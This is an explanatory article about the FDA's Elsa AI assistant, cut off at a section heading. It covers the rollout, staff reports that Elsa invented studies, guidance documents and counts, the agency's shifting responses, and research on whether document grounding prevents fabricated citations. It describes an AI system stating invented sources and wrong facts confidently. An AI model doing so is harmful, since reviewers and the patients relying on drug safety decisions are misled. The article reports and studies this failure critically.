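# Elsa, the FDA's AI assistant, and the reports that it invented studies

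## What Elsa is and why the FDA introduced it

Elsa is an AI assistant that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave to its whole staff on 2 June 2025. Employees type in a request, with documents attached if they wish, and Elsa returns an answer, a summary, a draft or computer code. Some of those employees assess whether drugs and medical devices are safe enough to sell. Seven weeks after the launch, CNN reported staff complaints that Elsa cited studies that do not exist. How much that matters depends on what work those employees do, what kind of program Elsa is, and what the agency wanted it to be used for.

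### What a reviewer does

The FDA is part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and regulates drugs, vaccines, medical devices and much of the food supply. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first send the agency results from laboratory and animal studies and trials in people, along with manufacturing details and a proposed label with the uses, doses and known risks. FDA scientists called reviewers then judge whether the evidence shows that the drug is safe and effective.

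FDA reviewers have a lot to read in a limited time. An application can run to more than 500,000 pages, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA aims for 'rapid or instant' drug reviews*. Buntz (2025), in *FDA's genAI push could save CDER hundreds of thousands of review hours*, gives the usual time as ten months for a standard drug review and six for a priority one (CDER is the FDA's drug center). For devices, Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, gives the example of a new surgical implant. Its reviewer may need earlier submissions, the FDA's clearances of related devices, the main clinical trial results and reports of harm from devices already on the market. Traditionally, the reviewer has had to collect all this from several internal systems.

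So a good part of a reviewer's job is establishing what studies found. Suppose a reviewer worries that a new drug might damage the liver, and reads in a summary that a large trial of a closely related drug found no such damage. If that statement is false, the reviewer may drop the question or leave a warning off the label, and the doctors who later prescribe the drug will have no easy way to find out. An invented finding of harm can also delay a drug that works.

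When someone challenges an FDA decision in court, the agency normally compiles the papers behind the decision into an administrative record. Jason Conaty, a regulatory lawyer quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality*, asked what happens to that process if AI played a part in the decision and nobody can reconstruct how.

### How a language model comes to invent a study

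Elsa runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it is given. The program computes how likely each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. Because questions in text are often followed by answers, and articles by summaries, a program that continues text well can answer questions, summarise and draft.

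Nothing in that loop checks whether a sentence is true. Buntz explains that the models predict tokens rather than facts, and that they make things up when there is little training text on a subject or the request is vague. Scientific references are probably among the easier things to imitate because they have a rigid form (surnames, a year, a title, a journal), which a model can fill in even when no such paper exists.

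False or unsupported output that a model presents as fact is usually called a *hallucination*. For a drug regulator, it helps to distinguish two kinds. In a *fabrication*, the cited source does not exist. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer asks whether a class of blood-pressure drugs harms the liver, and the model's answer cites a 2019 trial of 1,200 patients that found no harm, but there was no such trial. In a *misrepresentation*, the source exists but does not contain what the model attributes to it. In the same example, the 2019 trial would be real and would have found liver damage at the higher dose, but the model's summary would report no damage.

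A fabricated trial is easier for a reviewer to catch than a misrepresented one, because a search for it will find nothing and make the reviewer suspicious. A misrepresented trial turns up where the citation points, so the reviewer has to read the paper, or at least the right table in it, to notice the error.

The FDA knew about the risk of hallucinations before it launched Elsa. Its device center had already published a document, quoted by Buntz, on medical devices that use generative AI. The center warned that hallucinations can "introduce uncertainty in the device's behavior" and that in healthcare "highly accurate, truthful information is critical".

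### Fewer staff, faster decisions

The FDA introduced Elsa just after losing a large part of its workforce. In a fact sheet on its restructuring, HHS put the reduction at about 3,500 full-time FDA jobs and promised that it would not affect reviewers or inspectors. Buntz estimates that this cut the agency's staff from roughly 19,700 to 16,200.

The dismissals came on 1 April 2025. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Thousands of FDA staff fired in latest RIF* ("reduction in force"), cites FDA sources who said they mostly affected communications, policy and management. That is broadly what HHS had promised, although the cuts also removed the director of the Office of New Drugs, and Fierce Biotech's *FDA, facing 4% budget cut, launches generative AI tool Elsa* reports that staff involved in drug review were laid off. According to Medtech Insight's *HHS Restructuring And Job Cuts Could Weaken FDA, Experts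 Say*, FDA scientists who kept their jobs told a news agency that they were getting about twice as many product reviews as before. This is their own account, not an official count, but it is hard to reconcile with the assurance that review would continue unaffected. Athni notes that HHS began to rehire some people in May.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had told Congress that his department would "do more with less", according to NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*. The White House's budget proposal for 2026 would cut the FDA's budget by about 4%, to $6.8 billion, and remove 1,940 staff positions. Fierce Biotech reported that by June the agency had missed several of its target dates for decisions, including those for a GSK lung-disease drug and Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine.

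The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the agency introduced Elsa to reduce "busywork" and the time it takes to review new therapies. The FDA did not present Elsa as a substitute for the people it had lost, though outsiders naturally made that connection.

### From CDER-GPT to Elsa

Before Elsa, individual FDA centers were developing their own AI tools, including the drug center's CDER-GPT. *FDA Launches Its AI Tool 'Elsa' Ahead of Schedule*, from the newsletter of the consultancy The FDA Group, says the agency's leadership then unified these efforts under the Elsa brand, relying on the technology site Ars Technica for this account. Clinical Leader (2026), a trade publication, also traces Elsa to CDER-GPT.

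Elsa seems to have grown out of the drug center's work, but it is much less clear how much of the older tool survived in it. In May 2025 Buntz was still describing "cderGPT" as an idea under discussion, with OpenAI involved in the talks, yet Elsa launched on a model from one of OpenAI's competitors. An HHS spokesperson later told NOTUS that the FDA's earlier attempts at in-house AI had been a "failure". The name "cderGPT" may have covered more than one project.

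On 8 May 2025 the FDA (2025) announced that its scientific reviewers had completed a pilot of generative AI. Makary, who said he was "blown away" by the result, ordered every center to begin deployment immediately and finish by 30 June. As evidence, the agency quoted a drug-center official who reported doing in minutes work that used to take three days. It did not say how many reviewers took part in the pilot or give an error rate.

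The FDA launched Elsa on 2 June, four weeks early. *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool ‘Elsa’ ahead of schedule* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a video from Makary, an email to all staff and a training programme. In its launch release, the FDA called the rollout "ahead of schedule and under budget", without giving the budget, and credited "in-house experts across the centers".

It did not mention a contractor. According to BioSpace, the health news outlet STAT reported that the consulting firm Deloitte was developing Elsa and that the underlying model was Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic. An FDA reviewer who spoke to NOTUS in July also referred to Anthropic as the supplier.

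Elsa's cost is less certain. The Center for Reproductive Rights' *Request Under the Freedom of Information Act* (2025), a letter in which the legal advocacy group asked the FDA for its Elsa contracts, cites two figures from an Ars Technica article of 5 June 2025: $13.8 million to develop the original database and another $14.7 million to extend the tool across the agency.

A public contract record partly supports the larger sum. HigherGov's *75F40122A00001-75F40125F19011* (2025), an entry in a commercial database of federal contracts, shows an FDA order to Deloitte that began on 10 April 2025 and received one bid. The order had $14.7 million committed to it and could grow to $27.7 million. The amount and the month both fit, but the order is for "CDEROne Core Support" and does not mention Elsa, so the money may well have paid for other work at the drug center too. The two reported figures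 add up to $28.5 million, which is better read as the reported value of Deloitte's work around Elsa than as the price of Elsa alone.

### What staff got

The best description of Elsa is a privacy assessment that the FDA (2025) completed in September. By then Elsa used versions of both Claude and Google's Gemini (the agency later moved from Claude to Gemini). These versions were static, meaning they did not learn from what staff typed in, and the FDA did not use its own data to train them.

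Elsa had two modes. In the general chat, the model answered from what it had learned in training. In the document library chat, it first searched files the user had collected, then combined what it found with its general knowledge. Staff could also attach a document to a single request.

At that point, Elsa could not look anything up in the FDA's own systems. In May the FDA had promised that by 30 June all centers would be using a system "integrated with FDA's internal data platforms", and at the launch it described a secure platform for employees "to access internal documents". Yet in the September assessment the FDA stated that Elsa gave no access to any internal FDA database and drew no data from other internal systems. The launch description is compatible with the assessment if "access" meant that employees could upload internal documents and ask questions about them, but a reader of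 the launch release could easily have thought Elsa offered more access than that. The agency began connecting Elsa to its merged data platform, HALO, only in May 2026.

There is a smaller disagreement about where the system ran. Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025) places it in Amazon's GovCloud, a service for sensitive government data, while Athni places it in Google's cloud. Axios got its details from the FDA on the day of the launch, so the first version more likely ran on Amazon's service.

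### Office work and safety work

In the launch release the FDA described Elsa as a tool for "reading, writing, and summarizing", and then named more specific uses:

- Writing code to help build databases "for nonclinical applications". This looks like office work, though "nonclinical" is also the FDA's ordinary word for laboratory and animal studies, and the phrase could mean either.
- Comparing product labels. Much of this is clerical. It stops being clerical when the difference that the tool misses is a warning.
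- Reviewing clinical protocols. A protocol is the plan for a trial: who may take part, what dose they get, what the investigators measure and when they must stop. Mistakes here can reach the volunteers in the trial.
- Summarising adverse events "to support safety profile assessments". An adverse event is a medical problem in someone who used a product, whether or not the product caused it, and reviewers look for patterns in such reports to find out what harm a product does.
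- Identifying high-priority targets for inspection. A site that wrongly drops down the list may go uninspected for longer. The FDA wrote that it was already using Elsa for this, whereas Axios, working from the agency's advance summary, reported that it soon would.

Using Elsa to draft an email or tidy up meeting notes carries little risk, since the person who asked for the text usually knows what it should contain. Summarising adverse event reports is riskier, because someone who reads the summary instead of the reports would find it hard to notice a missing or invented case. James Zou, who works on biomedical data science at Stanford University, told BioSpace that using Elsa to identify adverse events was potentially high-risk, and that models can hallucinate even when they are only summarising documents.

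The FDA's release did not distinguish between administrative work and scientific review. *FDA launches Elsa AI tool to aid drug approvals*, a note from the law firm Hogan Lovells, found it unclear whether Elsa was mainly for administrative efficiency or for substantive scientific review. In the September assessment, the FDA called Elsa a "work-assisting tool" and specified that authorised staff would make all decisions. That leaves open how much of the reading behind those decisions a model may do.

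### The plan for a first pass

On 10 June, eight days after the launch, Makary and Vinay Prasad, who headed the FDA's center for vaccines and other biological products, published "Priorities for a New FDA" in the medical journal JAMA. They called generative AI a "top priority", according to Craven (2025), in *Makary, Prasad lay out priorities for FDA*, and planned to use it for a first-pass review of the documents that companies submit. The new assistant was part of that effort. They wrote that AI could "radically increase efficiency in the review process", as quoted in BioSpace's *Makary, Prasad Lay Out Mission for FDA in Journal Kennedy Called ‘Corrupt’*.

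In the same article, Makary and Prasad said they wanted pilot programmes that would give companies a decision in weeks. Besides the use of AI, companies would submit manufacturing plans, draft labels and packaging before their trials had finished, leaving less to review at the end. The two officials cited the COVID-19 pandemic as proof that very fast reviews are possible. Fierce Biotech noted that the FDA's faster review programme of that period had made no mention of AI.

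Having a model make the first pass over an application is very different from having it tidy up meeting notes. Reviewers working unaided decide for themselves which trials look odd and which tables to check. If they start from a model's summary instead, they may see no reason to open a study that the summary gets wrong, especially when a decision is due in weeks.

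## What staff said Elsa made up, and how the FDA replied

FDA employees began complaining to reporters about Elsa in the week it launched. In June they mostly described a hasty rollout and ordinary wrong answers, and accounts of invented studies followed in late July. Almost all of these employees spoke anonymously, and other outlets repeated their words, sometimes crediting them to the wrong person.

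### June 2025: a rushed launch and outdated names

STAT first reported the early launch, which its FDA sources called "rushed". According to Al-Faruque, they also accused the agency of "over-inflating its capabilities and failing to set guardrails". Other trade publications repeated this, including pharmaphorum in *Amid staff cuts, FDA looks to AI to 'optimise' reviews*, and BioSpace adds that some of STAT's sources saw Elsa struggle with simple tasks. An FDA insider who had no part in developing Elsa told BioSpace they had heard it "was nowhere near ready to launch". Most of these criticisms are about the rollout and give little detail about what Elsa got wrong.

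NBC News reported that some of Elsa's responses were incorrect or only partially accurate, according to BioSpace. That description is too general to identify the kind of error, because a partially accurate answer could misstate a source or leave something out. BioSpace asked HHS for comment and got no reply.

*FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) gives the most specific account from June. Two high-level FDA officials said they asked Elsa who the agency's commissioner and chief counsel were, and it named Robert Califf and Stacy Amin. Califf had left earlier that year and Amin in 2021, and the agency had no chief counsel at the time.

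One of the officials pointed out that the underlying model only had public data up to April 2024. That explains the outdated answer about Califf, who was still commissioner then, but not the one about Amin, who had left more than two years earlier. Newer data would not necessarily have fixed the answer about Amin. Neither answer is a fabrication, since both are real people who once held the job. An FDA employee would notice either mistake at once.

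Elsa also gave an outdated answer when asked who Robert F. Kennedy Jr. was, leaving out that he was the health secretary. It replied that it does not give personal opinions or discuss politics, then added that he had made statements about vaccines that conflict with the scientific consensus and with FDA positions. One of the officials expected the administration to dislike Elsa's answers on vaccines and seed oils, but did not present them as errors.

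A reviewer who spoke to Al-Faruque was satisfied. The reviewer uploaded test reports, asked Elsa questions about them, had it compare them with international technical standards, and then checked the responses. "It only had two minor mistakes," the reviewer said. Al-Faruque's launch-day article also mentions a reviewer, possibly the same one, whose first tests seemed to give accurate answers.

The FDA had already warned staff, in notices on the tool's screen from its first week, that Elsa's answers could be wrong. One notice read "Elsa can make mistakes. Please verify responses" and gave April 2024 as the limit of Elsa's knowledge. According to another, Elsa was not a "decision maker". Later in June, however, FDA officials told a conference that they had taken steps to keep Elsa from hallucinating like other AI tools, as Regulatory Focus (2025) reported.

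### CNN's report of 23 July

Sarah Owermohle's article for CNN drew on six current and former FDA officials. Three of them, all current employees, said that Elsa had made up studies or misrepresented real ones. CNN also cited documents it had seen. "Anything that you don’t have time to double-check is unreliable," one employee told CNN. "It hallucinates confidently."

People outside the agency were already making this complaint. PharmExec's *Can AI Accelerate Clinical Review at FDA?* (2025) quotes Marcel Botha, the head of the company 10XBeta, as saying in an interview two weeks earlier that Elsa's first release "was prone to hallucination". Botha does not work at the FDA and the article gives no source for his claim, so it adds little to the evidence.

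Walsh, the FDA's chief AI officer, responded to the charge of invented studies by telling CNN that Elsa was no different from many other large language models, and that they "could potentially hallucinate". He thus conceded that what the employees described can happen, but did not confirm any particular case.

Outlets disagree about who made that concession. Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies* credits it to Makary, and PharmExec in effect does the same. The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents* gives the full quotation and credits it to Walsh. CNN's own wording supports The Decoder, so the concession came from Walsh, the official in charge of the FDA's AI work.

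Makary replied differently, neither accepting nor denying that Elsa had invented studies. He told CNN, "I have not heard those specific concerns," as quoted in Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025), and added that staff did not have to use Elsa. Futurism attributes the remark about optional use to Walsh, but NBC Palm Springs' *FDA's AI Tool for Drug Approval Faces Accuracy Concerns* (2025), a brief from CNN's own news service, attributes it to Makary.

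Making Elsa optional is a weak answer to the charge that it invents studies, because a reviewer who avoids Elsa can still receive a colleague's memo without knowing that Elsa helped write it. CNN also asked Makary how Elsa could make the agency more efficient if staff had to check its work. He replied that people have to determine which information is reliable enough for major decisions, and that he thought the agency did this very well.

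#### The wrong count

Employees also tested Elsa with basic factual questions. According to Gizmodo, they asked how many drugs of a certain class the FDA had approved for children, and Elsa confidently gave a wrong answer. A wrong count is awkward to catch because, unlike a cited study, it gives the reader nothing to look up, so the only way to check it is to count again.

Elsa apologised when an employee corrected it. Futurism reports that it also told employees to verify its output. The apology is a weak safeguard, since a language model can produce one simply because apologies tend to follow corrections in text. The model may not have looked anything up, and its next number may still be wrong.

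Walsh's remedy, as Futurism reports it, was for staff to ask more detailed questions, which may well help when a request is vague. The question about children's drugs was already fairly precise, at least as Gizmodo describes it, and it has a definite answer. Elsa needed a list of approved drugs to count, but it had no access to the FDA's databases, and a more detailed question would not have supplied the list.

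CNN also raised the problem that Elsa's summaries could omit important findings, and Gizmodo expanded on it. Suppose an employee asks Elsa for a one-paragraph summary of a 20-page paper on a new drug. Every sentence might be accurate, but the summary could still leave out the one finding that would have alarmed an expert, and the employee could only discover this by reading the paper. No employee is reported to have caught Elsa doing this, so it remains a possible problem, unlike the errors staff said they had seen.

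#### How many of the six found Elsa useful

CNN reported that all six of its sources said Elsa could be useful for notes, summaries and email templates, and that three of them reported invented or misrepresented research. Fudzilla correctly attributes the favourable view to all six. Gizmodo wrote that three had found Elsa helpful for work such as meeting notes and summaries, probably by mistakenly using the number who reported the research problems.

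The employees who accused Elsa of inventing studies also thought it was fine for routine office writing. Their fairly narrow complaint was that it was unreliable for their most critical work. If only half of the sources had seen any use for Elsa, the other half might have looked like people who had already made up their minds against it.

### The press office's statement

On the day CNN published, William Maloney of the FDA's "rapid response" office sent Gizmodo a much more hostile reply. The FDA said CNN had "mischaracterized" the information the agency provided and taken it out of context. It also accused CNN of opening the story with "disgruntled former employees" and with people who had never tried the version of Elsa then in use. The statement ended: "The only thing 'hallucinating' in this story is CNN’s failed reporting." Engadget and Futurism received the same statement from HHS.

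This statement is the only official reply that disputes the report. The FDA's complaint about context concerns what it told CNN, presumably in the interviews with Makary and Walsh and any written answers, not what employees said about Elsa. Despite the statement's tone, it does not deny that Elsa invented studies.

The remark about former employees does not apply to the main witnesses. CNN spoke to some people who had left the agency, but it attributed the reports of invented studies to three current employees. They may have been disgruntled, but they could still have seen fake citations.

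The point about versions is stronger, because the FDA had said in June that significant updates to Elsa would come within the next month. Some of CNN's sources may therefore have been describing an older version than the one in use on 23 July. But if an update had stopped Elsa from making things up, the FDA had an obvious opportunity to say so in its statement. It did not identify the current version or say what had changed in it, and Walsh had just told CNN, in the present tense, that Elsa could hallucinate.

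Gizmodo wrote back to ask what CNN had mischaracterised and whether anything in the report was inaccurate. Maloney answered neither question. Engadget also asked HHS for more details and had received none when it updated its article on 24 July.

### Late July: a broken link and invented guidance

About a week after CNN's report, NOTUS published accounts from FDA staff that extended the problem beyond scientific studies.

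One employee, who had used Elsa only a little, asked it for a link to a reference in statute that the employee knew existed. The link did not work. This was a minor error. The law was real, so Elsa did not invent a source, but it may have invented the web address or given one that had since changed.

In a more serious example, an FDA reviewer told NOTUS that they had stopped using Elsa to draft letters to drug companies because it tended to make up guidance documents. The agency publishes these documents to tell companies how it interprets its rules and what evidence it expects, and reviewers cite them in their letters. "It seemed to quote the guidance," the reviewer said, "and it was believable enough that my colleagues went to look for it."

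The fabricated citation was persuasive enough that people who work with FDA guidance for a living searched the agency's network for it. If such a citation had gone out in a letter, a company might have spent time and money trying to meet a requirement the FDA had never set, though NOTUS does not report that this happened. The account of the search is second-hand, because the reviewer was passing on what colleagues had said.

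HHS answered NOTUS in a very different tone from the previous week's statement. "Anyone versed in large language models, knows that they inherently hallucinate," a spokesperson wrote, adding that this was why the FDA had put in "guardrails, disclaimers, and trainings". The spokesperson also said that Elsa had "markedly improved efficiencies across multiple job functions". On hallucination, the spokesperson went further than Walsh, who had said only that such models could hallucinate. But the concession was about language models in general, and NOTUS quotes no response from HHS on the invented guidance.

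The FDA's reply also partly answers the complaint from June that the agency had set no guardrails. The disclaimers existed, since Al-Faruque quoted them two days after the launch. The training existed too, but Engadget reports that in July both the training and the use of Elsa were voluntary, so a reviewer could use Elsa without being trained.

### How much weight the accounts can bear

Elsa quite likely invented studies. Employees told CNN that it did, a reviewer told NOTUS that it did the same with guidance documents, and language models are known to make this kind of error. Walsh and the HHS spokesperson, the two officials who addressed the question, both conceded that it was possible, though they had strong reason to deny it if they could.

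The evidence is narrower than the number of headlines suggests. STAT, NBC, Al-Faruque, BioSpace, CNN and NOTUS had their own sources, while Gizmodo, Futurism, Engadget, The Decoder and Fudzilla mostly repeated CNN. The first-hand evidence for invented studies consists of three employees' accounts and the documents CNN saw. The evidence for invented guidance comes from one reviewer, who was relaying colleagues' experience. Because the sources are anonymous, nobody outside those newsrooms can tell whether some of them spoke to more than one outlet.

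No outlet published the title of an invented study or a transcript showing an employee's question and Elsa's full answer. Outsiders therefore cannot check the errors themselves, or tell whether the requests were reasonable, whether the employee had attached a document, or how badly Elsa misrepresented the real research.

Some of the sources probably resented the agency's leadership. The employee who told NOTUS about the broken link called Makary's communications "so disingenuous" and said that staff were "being routinely disrespected and lied to". Their descriptions of the rollout therefore call for some caution. Their resentment is a weaker reason to doubt that the errors occurred, because CNN's sources volunteered what Elsa did well and the reviewer who spoke to NOTUS was cautiously optimistic about working with AI companies in future.

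The accounts cannot show how often Elsa made things up. The Decoder wrote that it "regularly fabricates studies", which goes beyond the employees' published words. An employee could say that a tool "hallucinates confidently" whether it invents one citation in ten or one in a thousand. The satisfied reviewer's count of two minor mistakes doesn't give a rate either, because Al-Faruque does not report how many answers the reviewer checked.

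The FDA could have settled this, but it has not published an error rate for Elsa. It did track Elsa's cost, which it put at $12,000 for the first four weeks and called "cost-effective" in an internal slide leaked to Gizmodo. Adam Rodman, an assistant professor at Harvard Medical School, told BioSpace that to test such a tool, the agency would need benchmarks and would have to compare the tool's decisions methodically with people's. Hogan Lovells wrote in its 2026 note on Elsa 4.0 that it was still unclear to what extent Elsa might hallucinate citations.

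### Elsa was not approving drugs

Some coverage went well beyond what employees had said. VICE said in a headline that the FDA's AI was "busy approving drugs", and wrote that Elsa put fabricated information into "reports and drug approvals". Gizmodo called Elsa the FDA's "new drug approval AI".

Elsa did not approve drugs and had no authority to. Its own notices reserved all regulatory decisions for human experts. Two FDA employees told CNN that it could not yet help with review work at all, as PharmExec reports, and Makary told CNN that most of the agency's scientists were using it for its "organization abilities", such as finding studies and summarising meetings. (Finding studies is hardly a safe use for a tool that sometimes invents them.)

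The administration had encouraged the misunderstanding. Kennedy testified in June that his department was already using AI to "increase the speed of drug approvals", and according to Gizmodo he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that AI would soon be used to approve new drugs "very, very quickly". In its launch release, the FDA said Elsa was already speeding up the review of trial protocols. Makary's description in July was much more modest. Both accounts could be true if a few reviewers used Elsa on protocols while most used it for meetings, but anyone who had followed the announcements would have expected more.

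None of these outlets reported a case in which the FDA approved, rejected or relabelled a product based on a study that Elsa had invented. That is somewhat reassuring, but employees could only tell reporters about errors that somebody had noticed, and those are the errors that did the least harm. A reviewer who accepted a misrepresented trial as accurate would not have known there was an error to report.

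## Whether tying answers to documents prevents invention

The FDA's main technical safeguard against invented studies was to have Elsa answer from documents and cite them. Walsh told a conference in June 2025, a month before CNN's report, that when staff work on documents, the system "forces citations", and so "it can't hallucinate".

Walsh soon narrowed this claim in a clarification to Regulatory Focus, saying that Elsa can't hallucinate if people use it with a document library and it has to cite from that library. Without one, he said, Elsa "could hallucinate just like any other large language model". The invented studies that employees described in July don't necessarily disprove his narrower claim, since nobody reported whether those employees were using a library.

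The narrower claim is still a strong one. "Can't" is only right if all of these things are true every time:

- Elsa's answer contains nothing from outside the library.
- The search finds the passages that matter.
- Every citation leads to a real passage.
- That passage supports everything in the sentence that cites it.

Elsa's answers probably drew on the model's general knowledge as well as the library. The library chat did so in the version that the FDA's privacy assessment describes, and nothing suggests that the June version was stricter. Whether the other conditions hold depends on why models invent references and on what happens to a document between the library and the answer.

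### Why a model makes up references

Without documents, a model relies only on its training. It learns the fixed format of a reference well, but the full author list of a minor paper may have appeared in its training data only once or twice.

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models without web search to supply it. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. When a model named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, the journal was right 97% of the time and the year 96%, but the author list was right only 52% of the time. When the list was wrong, the model had typically named the first author correctly and made up the others.

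Newer models did better, but the five released in 2026 still fabricated references 35.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which an FDA employee praised in NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* as the most useful AI tool staff had, fabricated references 13.0% of the time and got the authors right for only 28.7% of the real papers it identified. These rates may be higher than in everyday use, because in 50 of the 69 passages the reference that the researchers removed was itself a published fabrication.

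Rare facts are only part of the explanation. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) show that the usual training objectives would lead to errors even if the training text contained none. They asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's own dissertation, and none produced the right title or year. They also argue that training and testing can reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one-in-ten chance of guessing a title correctly earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know".

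Models can decline to give a reference instead of inventing one. Claude Opus 4.8 declined in 52.1% of its responses to Topaz and colleagues, stating that it could not supply reliable details. This reduced its fabrications to 10.2% of all responses, although 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated.

### How document grounding works

Document grounding deals with the missing knowledge. The model no longer has to have memorised a paper if the software can put the text of the paper in front of it. The retrieving form usually works like this:

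1. Software splits the documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. When someone asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way and picks out the passages whose numbers are closest.
3. It passes those passages to the model along with the question and an instruction to answer from them and cite them.
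4. The model writes the answer, token by token, just as it would without the documents.

Having the right passage in its input makes a model much more likely to write a faithful answer, but it can still write a sentence that the passage doesn't support. Unless the designers add a separate check, nothing compares the sentence with the passage. Kalai and colleagues write that their analysis also applies to models that search and retrieve.

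Elsa seems to have worked roughly this way. *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini* (Chew and Yang, 2026) describes a retrieval system built by Deloitte with embeddings, document stores and prompts tuned to Claude. It cites BioSpace's article for those details, but that article says only that Claude uses retrieval. The FDA's assessment confirms the general approach but not the details.

### One question, four wrong answers

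Suppose a reviewer puts 40 documents about a new blood-pressure drug into a library and asks whether the drug harms the liver. (The drug and the numbers are invented.) The answer is in an appendix to one trial report. At the higher dose, 9 of 400 patients had liver enzyme levels that suggest damage, compared with 1 of 400 at the lower dose. The trial excluded people who already had liver disease.

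The search may miss the appendix, which lists "ALT elevations" (ALT is a liver enzyme) but never uses the word "harm". The report's introduction describes the drug as "well tolerated, with no serious liver problems". If the software picks the introduction, Elsa can report that the drug is safe for the liver and cite a sentence that does appear in the report.

Even if the search finds the appendix, the model may misread it. It could swap the two columns and report 1 case in 400 at the higher dose, and the citation would still lead to the right table. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* documents this type of error in drafts of a lymphoma guideline. OpenAI's GPT took the wrong data from studies 15 times and made up 12 studies. Google's Gemini made fewer errors overall (36, against GPT's 62), but it often presented early-phase results as though they had already established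 a standard treatment, a mistake that drug reviewers are there partly to prevent.

A third answer gets both numbers right but leaves out that the trial excluded people with liver disease. Nothing in it is false, so it isn't a hallucination in the usual sense, but a reviewer who relies on it might not think to ask for a warning for those patients.

Finally, the model may add a claim from its training that appears in no document in the library, for instance that enzyme levels "return to normal when treatment stops, as with other drugs of this class". This might be true of the class, or the model might have made it up. If the claim appears between two cited sentences, a hurried reader could easily assume that it has the same support.

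Only that last error has to involve information from outside the library. A well-built system could completely prevent one form of it by using software to reject any citation that doesn't match a document in the library. That would be an improvement, and it is the most charitable reading of what Walsh meant. But it would not prevent the missed appendix, the swapped columns or the absent warning.

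#### The reviewer who uploaded test reports

In the only published account of an FDA employee testing Elsa on documents and checking the results, Al-Faruque's satisfied reviewer found "two minor mistakes" in answers about uploaded test reports. The reviewer thought they had seen so few errors because Elsa was working from uploads, and compared this use of Elsa to Google's NotebookLM, which answers from a user's own sources.

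This is mild evidence that grounding helps, but Elsa still made mistakes, which counts against "can't". The reviewer blamed them on the model's knowledge ending in April 2024. If that is correct, Elsa was drawing on its training even with the documents attached. That could easily have happened when the reviewer asked it to compare the reports with international standards, if the standards were not among the uploads. Al-Faruque does not report whether the reviewer was using a library with forced citations, so Walsh could fairly reply that he had a different setup in mind.

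Retrieval can still leave errors that are hard to spot, such as the swapped columns. Adam Rodman, the Harvard physician who called for benchmarks, told BioSpace that retrieval reduces the number of errors but that on complex tasks it might "make those remaining hallucinations harder to spot".

### Do the citations support the answers?

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing Walsh's claim. The researchers gave fourteen models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes care, together with sections retrieved from four clinical guidelines. The models had to back each claim with a word-for-word quotation. Software checked that the quotation appeared in the cited section, and a language model judged whether it supported the whole claim. Two of the researchers also judged a sample of 70 cases and mostly agreed with the judging model's verdicts.

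The conditions were favourable, because the researchers had the questions written from the guidelines and so knew that the answers were there. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims the quotation fully supports | Fully supported after a further search of the same sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
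| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

The better models almost never made up a quotation, but they did write claims that went further than the quotation. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation" to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The guideline sentence it quoted recommends the aspirin but does not mention when to start. Less often, the models turned a "should" into a "must" or applied advice for one group of patients to everyone.

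Much of this was poor quoting rather than invention. When Zhang and colleagues had a model search the same sections again, it found the missing support for most of the incomplete claims, as the last column shows. About 7% of GPT-5.4's claims and 15% of Claude Opus 5's still lacked full support. A reviewer checking an answer quickly also has only the quotation that came with it.

The instructions for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, required exact quotations, but 31% of the quotations it gave failed the researchers' check, even though they ignored differences in formatting. So an instruction to cite is not enough by itself. Walsh did not explain whether Elsa's citations were "forced" by an instruction or by software that checks them.

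Web search gives similar results. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a study by Shin and colleagues in which three current models wrote 270 reviews of cardiology topics with web search turned on. The researchers checked all 8,050 references against PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 29.6% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Only 0.6% of the errors were pure fabrications, or one or two in every thousand references.

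That is far below the 35.3% that Topaz and colleagues found for 2026 models without search. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Retrieval does seem to prevent most invented papers. In 77% of the remaining errors, the identifier was valid but belonged to a different article. Yesil Science describes these as real papers cited for claims they don't contain, but the figure measures only mismatched identifiers. The intended paper may still support the claim.

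### How Elsa changed

In 2025 staff had to upload the documents they wanted Elsa to use. At launch Elsa ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Law360's *FDA's AI Launch Raises Training And Accuracy Concerns*. A reviewer told NOTUS that the FDA did not give Elsa access to agency files because of patient privacy and because it did not want Anthropic's engineers to see them. Elsa also had no internet connection, which kept unreliable web pages out of its answers. But if a reviewer forgot to upload a document, Elsa's answer did not take it into account.

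#### From Claude to Gemini

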